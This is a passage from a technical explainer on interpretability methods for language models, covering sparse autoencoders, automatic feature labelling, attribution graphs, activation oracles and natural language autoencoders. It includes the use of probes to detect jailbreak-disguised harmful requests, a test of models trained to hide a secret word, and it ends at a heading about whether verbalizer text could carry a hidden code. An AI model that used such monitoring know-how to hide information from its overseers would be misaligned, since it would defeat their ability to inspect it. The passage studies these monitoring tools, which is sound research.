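| Error | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
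| Original activation | 3.2 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The squared error is 0.24. If λ is 0.3, a fourth feature would add 0.3 to the loss and reduce the squared error by at most 0.24, so training favours leaving that feature out. Dropping feature C would remove 0.3 from the loss but raise the squared error to 1.88, so training favours keeping C.

This loss does not measure whether a person could tell what A, B and C stand for. Researchers hope that a dictionary that uses few features at a time will contain features with one meaning each, but training does not test for this. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) make the related point that optimizing for reconstruction and sparsity is different from finding the structure that the model uses.

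### Splitting and absorption

The sparsity term can even make features harder to label correctly. Suppose a model represents most animals with a direction *a*, and dogs with *a* + *d*, where *d* is what sets dogs apart. A dictionary with the features *a* and *d* describes this well, but every dog activates two features, which adds 2λ to the loss. If the dictionary replaces *d* with a single feature for *a* + *d*, a dog adds only λ and the reconstruction is just as good. Training therefore favours the second dictionary, in which the "animal" feature does not activate on dogs.

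Researchers call this absorption, because the narrower feature has absorbed part of the broader one. The label "animal" would look right on the passages that activate the broader feature most, but if a third of the animals in a text are dogs, the feature misses that third. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against treating an inactive feature as a sign that the information is absent.

Features can also split. A larger dictionary may replace an "animal" feature with separate, accurate features for dogs, cats and horses, leaving none for animals in general. The number of concepts that seem to be in a model therefore depends partly on the dictionary size someone chose. The character-counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku splits in a similar way.

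### What larger dictionaries do not recover

Because of the error in the table, putting reconstructions into a running model makes its predictions worse, as the GPT-4 test with 16 million features showed. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied reconstruction errors in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models.

A simple linear formula applied to the original activation typically predicted about half of the error vector, though the figure ranged from 15% to 72% between dictionaries. This would not have worked if the errors were random. Larger dictionaries also mostly did badly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

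The other half of the error, which can't be predicted linearly, is the more serious problem. The linearly predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, presumably because larger dictionaries had learned features that smaller ones lacked. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size across dictionaries whose widths differed by orders of magnitude. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on the nonlinear part, it reconstructed that part poorly and its features were harder to interpret. Yet the nonlinear part contributed to the rise in prediction error in proportion to its size, so the model does use it.

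Allowing more features to be active at once reduced the remainder, but it also makes the explanation of each activation longer. This tradeoff between accuracy and readability arises before anyone has written a label. Using the reconstructions from earlier layers also reduced the remainder but did not remove it.

Researchers who want to test one feature can avoid the damage from reconstruction error by changing the feature's value, decoding, and adding the original error back. The activation then differs from the original only by the edit. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend this because the measured effect would otherwise mix the effect of the edit with that of the reconstruction error. The dictionary still does not explain the error.

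### A different dictionary each time

Training an SAE starts from random weights, so a different random seed can produce different features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues measured this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) with 96 SAEs that differed only in their seed. Each SAE learned 16,384 features from the same layer of GPT-2. The researchers counted two features as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

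On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features recurred nearly every time, but some almost never did. These unstable features fired less often, and 39% of their automatic labels included "substring", compared with 11% for the stable features. Removing stable features also damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower firing rate.

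Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise, but each run divided the region differently. Similarly, one person might describe positions on a field by distance north and east, and another by distance north-east and north-west. Both descriptions are complete, but the field itself has no preferred directions. A label could therefore describe one of these features accurately even though the feature reflects an arbitrary division of the space by the SAE.

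Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked the features of an SAE by how much worse the model predicted without each one, a common way to pick features for study. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run. Only about 27 of 50 features picked at random would have had no match.

The cause is a quirk of language models called massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few neurons at certain tokens. They make one direction account for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied. An SAE can build this direction in endless ways. To produce (12, 0, 0), for example, one run might use these two features at strength 10:

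10 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 10 × (0.6, −0.8, 0) = (12, 0, 0)

Another run might use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), which reconstruct the activation equally well but match neither of the first two. Removing one feature from the first pair leaves (6, ±8, 0), which has a large value in the second neuron, where there should be a zero. The removed feature then looks vital, mostly because nothing now cancels the other feature's value in that neuron.

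This need not contradict the finding that stable features account for most of the effect in GPT-2, because the features that rebuild the dominant direction make up only about 1% of a dictionary. Across all features, Delisle and Tan found that importance and reproducibility were weakly correlated. That 1% is still a problem because people usually look at the features ranked most important.

Massive activations also distort the standard reconstruction score. On the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. As in the shop example, one direction dominates the score. If that direction holds 99.9% of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it correctly, missing a third of the rest lowers the score by only 0.03 percentage points.

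Delisle and Tan fixed this fault fairly simply, by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, and the damage to the model's predictions fell by up to 44%. The two Gemma 2 models they tested had little of the problem to begin with. But the share of all features that recurred stayed between 44% and 68%, so the fix makes the important features reliable but not the whole dictionary.

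### Would a random dictionary do as well?

We don't know the true features of a language model, so we can't check an SAE's dictionary against them directly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore made artificial activations from 3,200 features they had defined themselves, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were common and most were rare, as in real models. The researchers gave four kinds of SAE the right dictionary size and the right number of active features.

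All four dictionaries explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%. A dictionary can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features. A reader concerned about a rare behaviour may most want the rare features.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on a real model, Gemma-2-2B, but restricted the training of some of them. Under the mildest restriction, each feature's direction could move at most 37 degrees from its random starting point.

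| Test | Normal SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Despite these results, training does achieve something. A limit of 37 degrees leaves plenty of room to learn, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6. When they fixed the encoder instead, only about 30% of features had labels with an accuracy above 0.7.

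The small gaps in the table still show that these tests can't distinguish a well-learned dictionary from a mediocre one. The label test used 50 passages that activated the feature and 50 random ones, and a balanced set like this hides false alarms. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment of SAEs.

### Competing with a simple probe

We can also judge a dictionary by whether it helps with practical tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAEs with ordinary probes on 113 classification tasks, such as spotting front-page headlines. For the SAE version, they picked the features that differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on those alone. They expected this to help when data were scarce, unbalanced or badly labelled, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features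 should be less able to learn spurious patterns.

It did not help on average in any of those conditions. With plentiful data, SAE probes beat the best simple method on only 2.2% of the tasks. Giving them features from the whole text raised this to 19.6%, but comparing them with a better baseline that also used the whole text lowered it to 8.7%.

A readable feature label can mislead. A feature labeled "mentions of living rooms" identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64, and the feature did not respond to the French for "living room". The label should have included "in English", because without those words a reader would naturally assume that the feature stood for the idea of a living room.

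In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests, a task closer to safety work. Some requests were disguised with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying) that were absent from the training data. A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUROC of about 0.999 on this new data. A single SAE feature did much worse. About 20 features were enough to fit the training data, but they did not transfer as well as the probe.

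The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions. Compared with probes on the raw activations, these probes scored 0.002 lower in AUROC on familiar data and 0.048 lower on new data. Training the SAE further on conversations reduced the gap on new data to 0.039. So the reconstructions were missing some information about harmful intent, which a test on familiar data would barely have revealed. Partly because of these results, the team made research on SAEs a lower priority.

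*AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), tested detection and steering on 500 concepts. The concepts came from the labels of SAE features, so one might have expected the test to favour SAEs.

| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Logistic regression probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, feature chosen using examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
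| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Much of the poor detection performance comes from the labels. When the researchers used examples of a concept, rather than the existing labels, to find the best feature, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionaries often contained a usable feature with the wrong label. Choosing features this way did not improve steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got much better steering by choosing both the features and their labels differently. They matched features to topic tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They kept at most the 50 best matches from each site and tuned the strength of each feature separately. On several of the sites, the chosen features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA, a form of retraining that needs little compute, but not as well as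 prompting. This shows that some features have the effects their labels suggest, but it is weaker evidence about a feature picked at random from the dictionary.

### Concepts nobody specified

Defenders of SAEs reply that these are the wrong tests. They say that someone with labelled examples of harmful requests should train a probe, because a probe learns exactly the distinction in the labels, and that an SAE is for cases where nobody knows what to look for. In a discussion of the DeepMind results, interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that work better on new data. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* accepts that the probing results matter little to anyone who wants SAEs only for discovery.

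There is some evidence that SAEs do help with discovery. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best SAE features for telling harmful requests from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected this flaw, and doubt they would have noticed it with linear probes alone. The correction also improved the data for the linear probe that later beat the SAE, so comparing their performance understates what the SAE contributed.

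Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems in two datasets. The output of a feature that fired on ungrammatical text often differed from the labels in a well-known dataset of grammar judgements, and most of the sentences where they differed were ungrammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the examples, the result differed from the dataset's label for a quarter of them. In the other dataset, which was meant to separate human from AI writing, a punctuation feature distinguished the two surprisingly well because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop.

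However, they found that an ordinary probe could have revealed both faults, by running it over a large collection of text and reading the highest-scoring passages. SAEs are more convenient because public websites already list labeled features. An SAE can also bring up several unrelated patterns at once, while a probe gives only one.

Marks's favourite use of a sparse dictionary involved a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. He and his colleagues picked out the features that seemed to be about gender and removed them. They didn't need data that separated gender from profession, as a probe would. But someone later showed that deleting gendered words also worked well, and Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed.

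The defenders have a good case that probing is the wrong test for SAEs, but in most of these examples a method needing fewer resources would have found the same thing. They also don't address the information about harmful intent that was lost in reconstruction, and a dictionary can't help anyone discover a concept it leaves out. Another participant in the discussion suggested treating SAEs like clustering, a standard way of sorting data into groups that is often useful for generating ideas without showing the true categories.

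### Tracing an answer through a substitute model

A dictionary describes the activations at one layer, but not how one feature leads to another. Attribution graphs try to fill this gap. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built them at Anthropic as follows:

1. Train a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts what a model's MLPs will output instead of reconstructing their input. It too uses a few features at a time from a large dictionary.
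2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLPs to make a substitute model.
3. For one prompt, copy the attention patterns from the original model and add back the transcoder's errors, so that the substitute gives the same output.
4. Draw an arrow from each active feature to each later one it affects. The strength of the arrow is the first feature's activation times the weight that connects the two.
5. Remove the weak arrows and group features that seem to have the same meaning.

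*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known example. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to activate features that promote the word "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly, but more weakly.

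To test this, the researchers replaced the Texas features in the original model with California features taken from a similar prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence of causal faithfulness, since the graph predicted what the new answer would be. It also suggests that the model identified the state as a step toward naming the capital.

The method often works less well. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. In *Circuit Tracing*, the best substitute for a smaller model chose the same next token as the original about half the time without the errors added back. Adding them makes the outputs match, but part of the graph then runs through error terms that nobody can interpret.

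A successful edit can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which changing a direction altered a model's answer through a route that had been inactive until the intervention, so the edit worked but did not show how the model normally produces its answer. For Dallas, the graph and the intervention support each other, which makes that kind of accident less likely. But the graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model moved information about Dallas to the end of the sentence.

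## How much do short labels say about a feature?

A sparse autoencoder identifies each feature only by a number, so someone has to work out what the feature stands for. Dictionaries often hold tens or hundreds of thousands of features, so language models write nearly all the labels and other language models check them. In *AxBench*, picking features by these labels worked much worse than picking them with examples. The labels may have been false, too vague, or attached to features with no clear meaning, and each problem needs a different fix.

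### How a feature gets its label

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network over a large collection of text and record how strongly the feature fires on each token.
2. Pick out some passages on which it fires, traditionally the ones on which it fires most.
3. Show them to a language model, the explainer, with the firing tokens marked, and ask for a phrase that says what they have in common.
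4. Give the phrase to another language model, the scorer, and test whether it can use the phrase to predict the feature's behaviour on new text.

Besides simulation and detection, scorers often use fuzzing, a test in which they see passages with some tokens marked and judge whether those tokens fit the label.

EleutherAI, the research group behind a widely used open-source labelling program, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only when it follows "don't". The label "the word *stop*" would cover every case where the feature fires, but also many where it doesn't.

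### Why the labels come out too broad

The usual evidence doesn't rule out the broad label. The explainer receives passages in which people write "don't stop", but none in which a bus stops and the feature does not activate. Scoring then does little to correct the mistake. Suppose 90% of the feature's activations are on "stop" after "don't" and the other 10% are on "stop" after "won't". A test has 100 passages that activate the feature and 100 that do not. If the non-activating passages are random text, perhaps two of them contain "stop" and can expose the mistake. If they are close negatives, all 100 contain "stop" without "don't" or "won't".

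| Label | Accuracy with random negatives | Accuracy with close negatives |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 99% | 50% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 95% | 95% |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100% | 100% |

When the negative examples are chosen at random, the label that is far too broad scores higher than the one that is slightly too narrow. An explainer that tries several labels and keeps the one with the highest score will therefore tend to keep broad labels.

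Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, built a test with close negatives by searching for sentences similar to those that activate a feature. The test exposed biases in existing labelling methods, which tended to produce overly broad labels. They also had the explainer write each label in several parts, so that it could describe a feature with more than one meaning, and refine the label over repeated rounds. Both changes improved the labels.

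A broad label is a particular problem when people rely on a feature to warn them of something. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) points out that a feature labeled "harmful requests" may fire on only some harmful requests. People would then be falsely reassured when it doesn't fire on the others.

Close negatives can also show that a label is entirely wrong. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that seemed to fire when a model reasons. They inserted words that often accompany reasoning into other text, and used a language model to look for counterexamples to the label. They found no feature that tracked reasoning. The features seem to have responded to the accompanying words instead, much as some lie-detecting probes responded to disobedience.

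### One label, 101 features

Even a true label may not identify a single feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, studied 722 features that researchers had labeled by hand in two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82% shared a label with at least one other feature. For example, 101 features had the label "plural nouns".

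McCann measures the ambiguity of labels in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities. Singling out one of four features takes two bits. Suppose two of the four are labeled "plural nouns", one "she" and one "legal terms". The labels "she" and "legal terms" each identify a single feature, but "plural nouns" leaves one bit of ambiguity. Half the features have that label, so the average ambiguity is half a bit, and the labels supply the other 1.5 bits.

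In general, if *N* is the number of features and *n* the number that share a given label,

bits supplied = log₂ *N* − Σ (*n*/*N*) · log₂ *n*

where the sum runs over all the different labels. For the 722 features, log₂ 722 is 9.50. The ambiguity comes from these labels:

| Label | Features | Ambiguity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| "plural nouns" | 101 | (101/722) × 6.66 = 0.93 |
| "plural animate nouns" | 36 | (36/722) × 5.17 = 0.26 |
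| "promotes singular verbs" | 25 | (25/722) × 4.64 = 0.16 |
| 103 other labels used more than once | 431 | 1.50 |
| 129 labels used only once | 129 | 0 |
| Total | 722 | 2.85 |

The labels therefore supply 9.50 − 2.85 = 6.65 bits, or 70% of the information needed to identify a feature. The remaining 2.85 bits correspond to 2^2.85, or about seven, equally likely candidates. This is a kind of geometric average, and it hides how much the number of candidates varies between labels. More than half of the labels fit only one feature, but a feature picked at random has a label that fits more than 20 features on average, because so many features are in large groups that share a label.

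One can object that nobody meant these labels to be unique names. "Oak" describes a tree well even though there are many oaks, and anyone who needs to refer to a particular feature can use its layer and number. Many of the features are also in different layers, and a network may well represent plural nouns at several stages. McCann accepts that some of this repetition may be harmless.

Knowing a feature's layer resolves only part of the ambiguity, though. The 101 "plural nouns" features come from 18 places in the two models, an average of more than five per place. The ten features called "she" all come from one place, as do the nine called "he". Features that share both a label and a place either do the same thing, which would mean the dictionary has split one concept many times, or differ in ways that their labels leave out.

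Judging by the researchers' own notes, at least some of the "plural nouns" features seem to differ. The researchers describe some as active in algebra, in scientific writing or in several languages, and others as predicting words such as "are". Of the 70 features with notes, 39 have a note containing a hedge such as "mostly" or "except". The researchers expressed all these distinctions in ordinary English, but the labels, which averaged three words, were too short to include them.

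The exact figures depend on the collection. Its most common labels mostly concern singular and plural, so a random sample of a dictionary might have less overlap. But McCann counted two labels as the same only if they matched exactly, which may understate the overlap. "Promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" count as three labels, although they seem to mean much the same, and together they cover 41 features. The feature counts also differ slightly from the total of 722. McCann gives 470 for one model and 277 for the other, which makes 747, or 746 without the one duplicate he mentions.

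Overlap matters most when a claim depends on the label, such as "the model uses a plural-noun feature to choose the verb", which could refer to any of 101 features. Ordinary scoring tests one feature at a time, so it can't detect this problem. McCann proposes pairing each feature with the features most similar to it. For each pair, the test would check whether the feature's label helps a scorer tell apart texts that activate only one of the two. A label that fits both equally well would score 0.5. The test would take about 32 times as many language model calls as ordinary scoring, and McCann has not yet tried it on real labels.

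### Good labels for an untrained network

If labels describe what a network has learned, they should work badly on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using several Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on versions with random weights, then had Llama 3.1 70B label and score 100 features from each SAE.

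The scores were similar in many cases, and for the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest models, and an earlier study of one-layer models had also found that scores could distinguish trained models from random ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new list of random numbers each time a token appeared, so the same word never had the same numbers twice. The scores fell to about chance, which shows that the test can detect labels that describe nothing.

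The labels for the random networks were probably true. A random network receives the same numbers for "river" each time the word appears, and its fixed weights preserve much of that pattern in later layers. An SAE can then find a feature for "river", and the label "the word *river*" will predict well when it activates. But the feature reflects the input text, so we can't use it to learn what training achieved.

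Trained and random models differed when Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract things. In the random models, most features responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average label score is not evidence that SAEs find something of interest in trained models, though they do not conclude that SAEs find nothing.

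### Scoring a label without reading it

A scorer can sometimes earn a high score without using the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, re-examined fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, a public website that lists SAE features with their labels. The program that built these tests marked tokens in two ways:

- In passages that activated the feature, it marked only tokens on which the feature was fairly strong, at least 30% of its peak.
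- In the other passages, it marked a fixed number of tokens, calculated from all the tokens on which the feature was active at all, however weakly.

Passages that activate a feature usually have fewer marks than passages that don't. For GPT-2 features, the averages were 1.9 and 3.6. In one set of 25 passages, every activating passage had one mark and every other passage had two, so counting marks is enough to classify all 25 correctly.

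| Method, on 500 features from GPT-2 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language models that read the label | 0.838 |
| Counting marks, given the number used in non-activating passages | 0.969 |

That rule has an advantage because it is given the count to look for. Chen also tested a rule that has to infer the count from the marks alone. On another 500 features, this second rule scored 0.902, against 0.844 for the language models. On a small set of newer tests with Gemma, the second rule had no clear lead.

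The language models may not have used the shortcut. When Chen rebuilt the tests so that both kinds of passage had the same pattern of marks, the counting rule fell to chance level (0.499), but Llama 3.1 70B's score changed by only 0.001. The stored scores may therefore be valid, but nobody could have known this from the scores alone, because a method that never reads the label does better on the original tests.

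Chen's most useful check was to swap each feature's label for one from another feature. On ordinary passages without such clues, a commercial scoring model called Jev predicted the activations of 49 features with an average correlation of 0.331 using the right labels and 0.013 using the swapped ones. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 and 0.019. The labels therefore carry information about when a feature fires, though a correlation of 0.331 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Chen did not find that the shortcuts had caused published comparisons to rank dictionaries incorrectly.

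### Bad label or bad feature?

A low score could mean that the explainer missed a pattern or that there was no pattern to find. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for telling these cases apart and tries it on 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Three language models each wrote a label for every feature. Three experts then compared the labels with 20 passages per feature, chosen from across the range of activation strengths. Each expert judged between 138 and 168 features or pairs of features by hand in about two hours, and a classifier extended those judgements to the remaining features.

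| Diagnosis | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labels fit | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| No coherent pattern in the passages | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| The labels missed a pattern of spelling or form | 0.4% | 7% | 5% |
| The labels missed a topic, field or tone | 4% | 1% | 4% |
| Two features split one concept arbitrarily | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

On these figures, about half the features have labels that fit, and most of the failures are due to the feature rather than the wording of its label. A better explainer would help little with a feature that has no pattern. Reading one label at a time also won't reveal the rare cases where features are split arbitrarily. One feature fired on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Each label looked fine alone, and an expert noticed the split only by comparing them.

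The percentages are rough because the experts' diagnoses of individual features were often unreliable, although the experts agreed on the main cause of failure. One of the researchers, with help from a language model, diagnosed 233 features more carefully. Against these diagnoses, each expert's results had an average F1 score of about 0.4 across the five categories, and the three experts' combined results had 0.62. The judgements that the classifier filled in scored lowest, at 0.23 to 0.29.

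Automatic scores were worse than experts at identifying features with no coherent pattern, which is the task that matters most here. A rule that used only scores identified 10% of these features and classified 58% as well explained. The experts identified between 67% and 87%.

Some of the features labeled "no coherent pattern" may also be more coherent than that label suggests. The experts looked at weak activations as well as strong ones, and Cammarata found that weak activations can make a neuron seem more mixed than it is. Kim and colleagues also note that their categories don't cover features whose meaning lies in their effect on the output.

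### What a feature does

Most labels describe the input that makes a feature fire but, as with neurons, the feature's effect on the output can be quite different. The hand-written labels in McCann's collection include both descriptions of inputs, such as "plural nouns", and descriptions of effects on the output, such as "promotes plural verbs".

One can estimate a feature's effect on the model's output without running the model on any text. In its last step, a language model compares the final activation with a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and gives a higher score to tokens that match better. Comparing the feature's direction with the same lists shows which tokens the feature promotes. EleutherAI's program can give these tokens to the explainer as additional evidence.

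*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) applied this comparison to whole dictionaries. One feature in Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled", which makes it easy to name. Averaged over layers, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models promoted a similarly coherent set of tokens. That share depends on cut-offs that Liu and Deng set by inspecting examples, so the trend across layers is more informative. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in the first layers promoted a coherent set of tokens, but over half did in the last layer. The pattern reversed when they compared features with input tokens instead. Many early features in this model can therefore be labelled by what triggers them, while a late feature may need a label for its effect.

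They checked the predictions by switching features off. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, this changed the predicted token's score more than switching off a similar-sized feature without a coherent set. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with at most 0.13 for the other features. Even a change of 0.8 roughly doubles or halves a token's odds. They tested each feature on the passage that activated it most, so its effect in ordinary text may be smaller.

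Some features have neither an obvious trigger nor an obvious effect on the next word. Liu and Deng found features that mainly change which tokens the next layer attends to, and switching these off changed the attention much more than switching off comparable features did. Describing this role in ordinary English is possible but takes more than a phrase such as "plural nouns", because the description has to include which part of the model uses the feature and what happens as a result.

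Paulo and colleagues therefore score some labels by changing the feature and testing whether the label fits the resulting change in the model's output. This intervention score accounted for some features that the usual scores had missed. It is also closer to causal faithfulness than any test of when a feature fires.

### Better labels

A stronger explainer model writes slightly better labels. In Chen's comparison, labels by GPT-4o mini scored 0.098 higher in correlation than those by the older GPT-3.5 Turbo on Neuronpedia's stored passages. On ordinary passages the gain was 0.062, but with only 49 features, that could have been due to chance.

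It may be possible to label features without example passages. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained a language model to write a label for a feature when they inserted the feature's direction into the model's own activations. Their best version agreed with Neuronpedia's label for 56% of features sampled from a whole dictionary, and for 80.5% of the lowest-numbered features, which the dictionary's training prioritizes. In the latest layer they tested, agreement on the broader sample was at most 24.5%. The method saves computation, but agreement with Neuronpedia's label doesn't show that a label is accurate. The model was trained and tested on labels inferred from activating passages, so it may well learn to repeat those labels' faults, even though the researchers filtered out the vaguest ones.

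The hardest test of a label is to replace the feature's real activations inside the running network with activations predicted from the label. Tigges and colleagues had some success doing this with neurons, but *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports mostly negative results from an attempt with SAE features.

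## Can a network's internal state be described in ordinary prose?

A label of three or four words has to cover everything that a feature does across many texts. Some researchers have instead trained language models to read a whole activation and describe it in sentences. Anyone can read these descriptions, but a fluent model can add details that the activation does not contain, and the prose gives few clues about which details those are.

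### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs from copies of the models they wanted to explain. The oracle's prompt contains some placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the activation they want to explain, *v*, to the oracle's own activation *h* at a placeholder:

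*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖

The scaling gives *v* the same length as *h*, whichever layer *v* came from. The researchers then train the oracle on about a million examples with known answers. Some questions are about the instructions the original model received, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and others require the oracle to give the words just before or after the activation's position.

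Oracles can answer questions quite unlike these. In one test, models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time from activations on prompts that did not contain it, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that used the model's internals.

An activation holds a good deal of information about the preceding text, so an oracle could answer correctly by working out roughly what the text was, without reading the model's reasoning. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, call this text inversion and list it among the main problems, alongside invented details and vagueness. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that on some tasks, descriptions of activations gave no information beyond what the describing model could have got from the input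 text.

One simple safeguard is to ask several times. In a version of the secret-word test, Bauer and colleagues found that 46.6% of single answers were right. When they kept only answers that at least eight of ten attempts agreed on, 94.3% were right, but this left answers for only 19.4% of cases.

A question can suggest its own answer. An oracle asked whether a model represents the user as Russian may just guess yes, which is one reason to prefer a method that describes an activation without needing a question.

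### How a natural language autoencoder works

Anthropic published such a method in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of the model they are studying. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. They train the pair as follows:

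1. Take an activation *h* from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, and scale it to length 1.
2. Put *h* into the verbalizer's prompt, in the place where the numbers for a word would normally go. The prompt asks for a description in four or five short snippets.
3. Give only the description to the reconstructor, a copy of the model that stops at the layer *h* came from. Its activation at the last token, after a simple linear adjustment, is the reconstruction *ĥ*.
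4. Score the description by −‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², which is higher when the reconstruction is closer.
5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer more likely to write high-scoring descriptions.

If one description of an activation leads to a squared error of 0.6 and another to an error of 0.4, training makes descriptions like the second more likely, whether or not its sentences are true.

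This process cannot start with two unmodified copies of the model, because the verbalizer has never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a word and outputs nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes what a language model would be "thinking about" as it predicts the next word. The verbalizer learns to produce Claude's description from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. Claude is given only the text, so its descriptions are educated guesses about the activation. The warm start alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

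Reconstruction doesn't require readable text either. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while FVE kept rising. To prevent this, training also penalises the verbalizer for drifting away from its style after the warm start:

objective = −‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² − β · KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(*p*_now / *p*_start) over the tokens the verbalizer writes, where *p*_now is the probability it gives a token now and *p*_start is the probability it gave that token after the warm start. The constant β sets the weight of the penalty. A token whose probability has risen from 0.25 to 0.5 contributes 0.7. A meaningless string whose probability has risen from 0.0005 to 0.5 contributes 6.9, so it has to improve the reconstruction a lot to be worth using.

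The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Their descriptions also became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly. When another model classified texts using only the descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations, its accuracy rose from 83% to 86%. NLAs also take a lot of compute to run. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so it is impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

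### Could the text contain a code?

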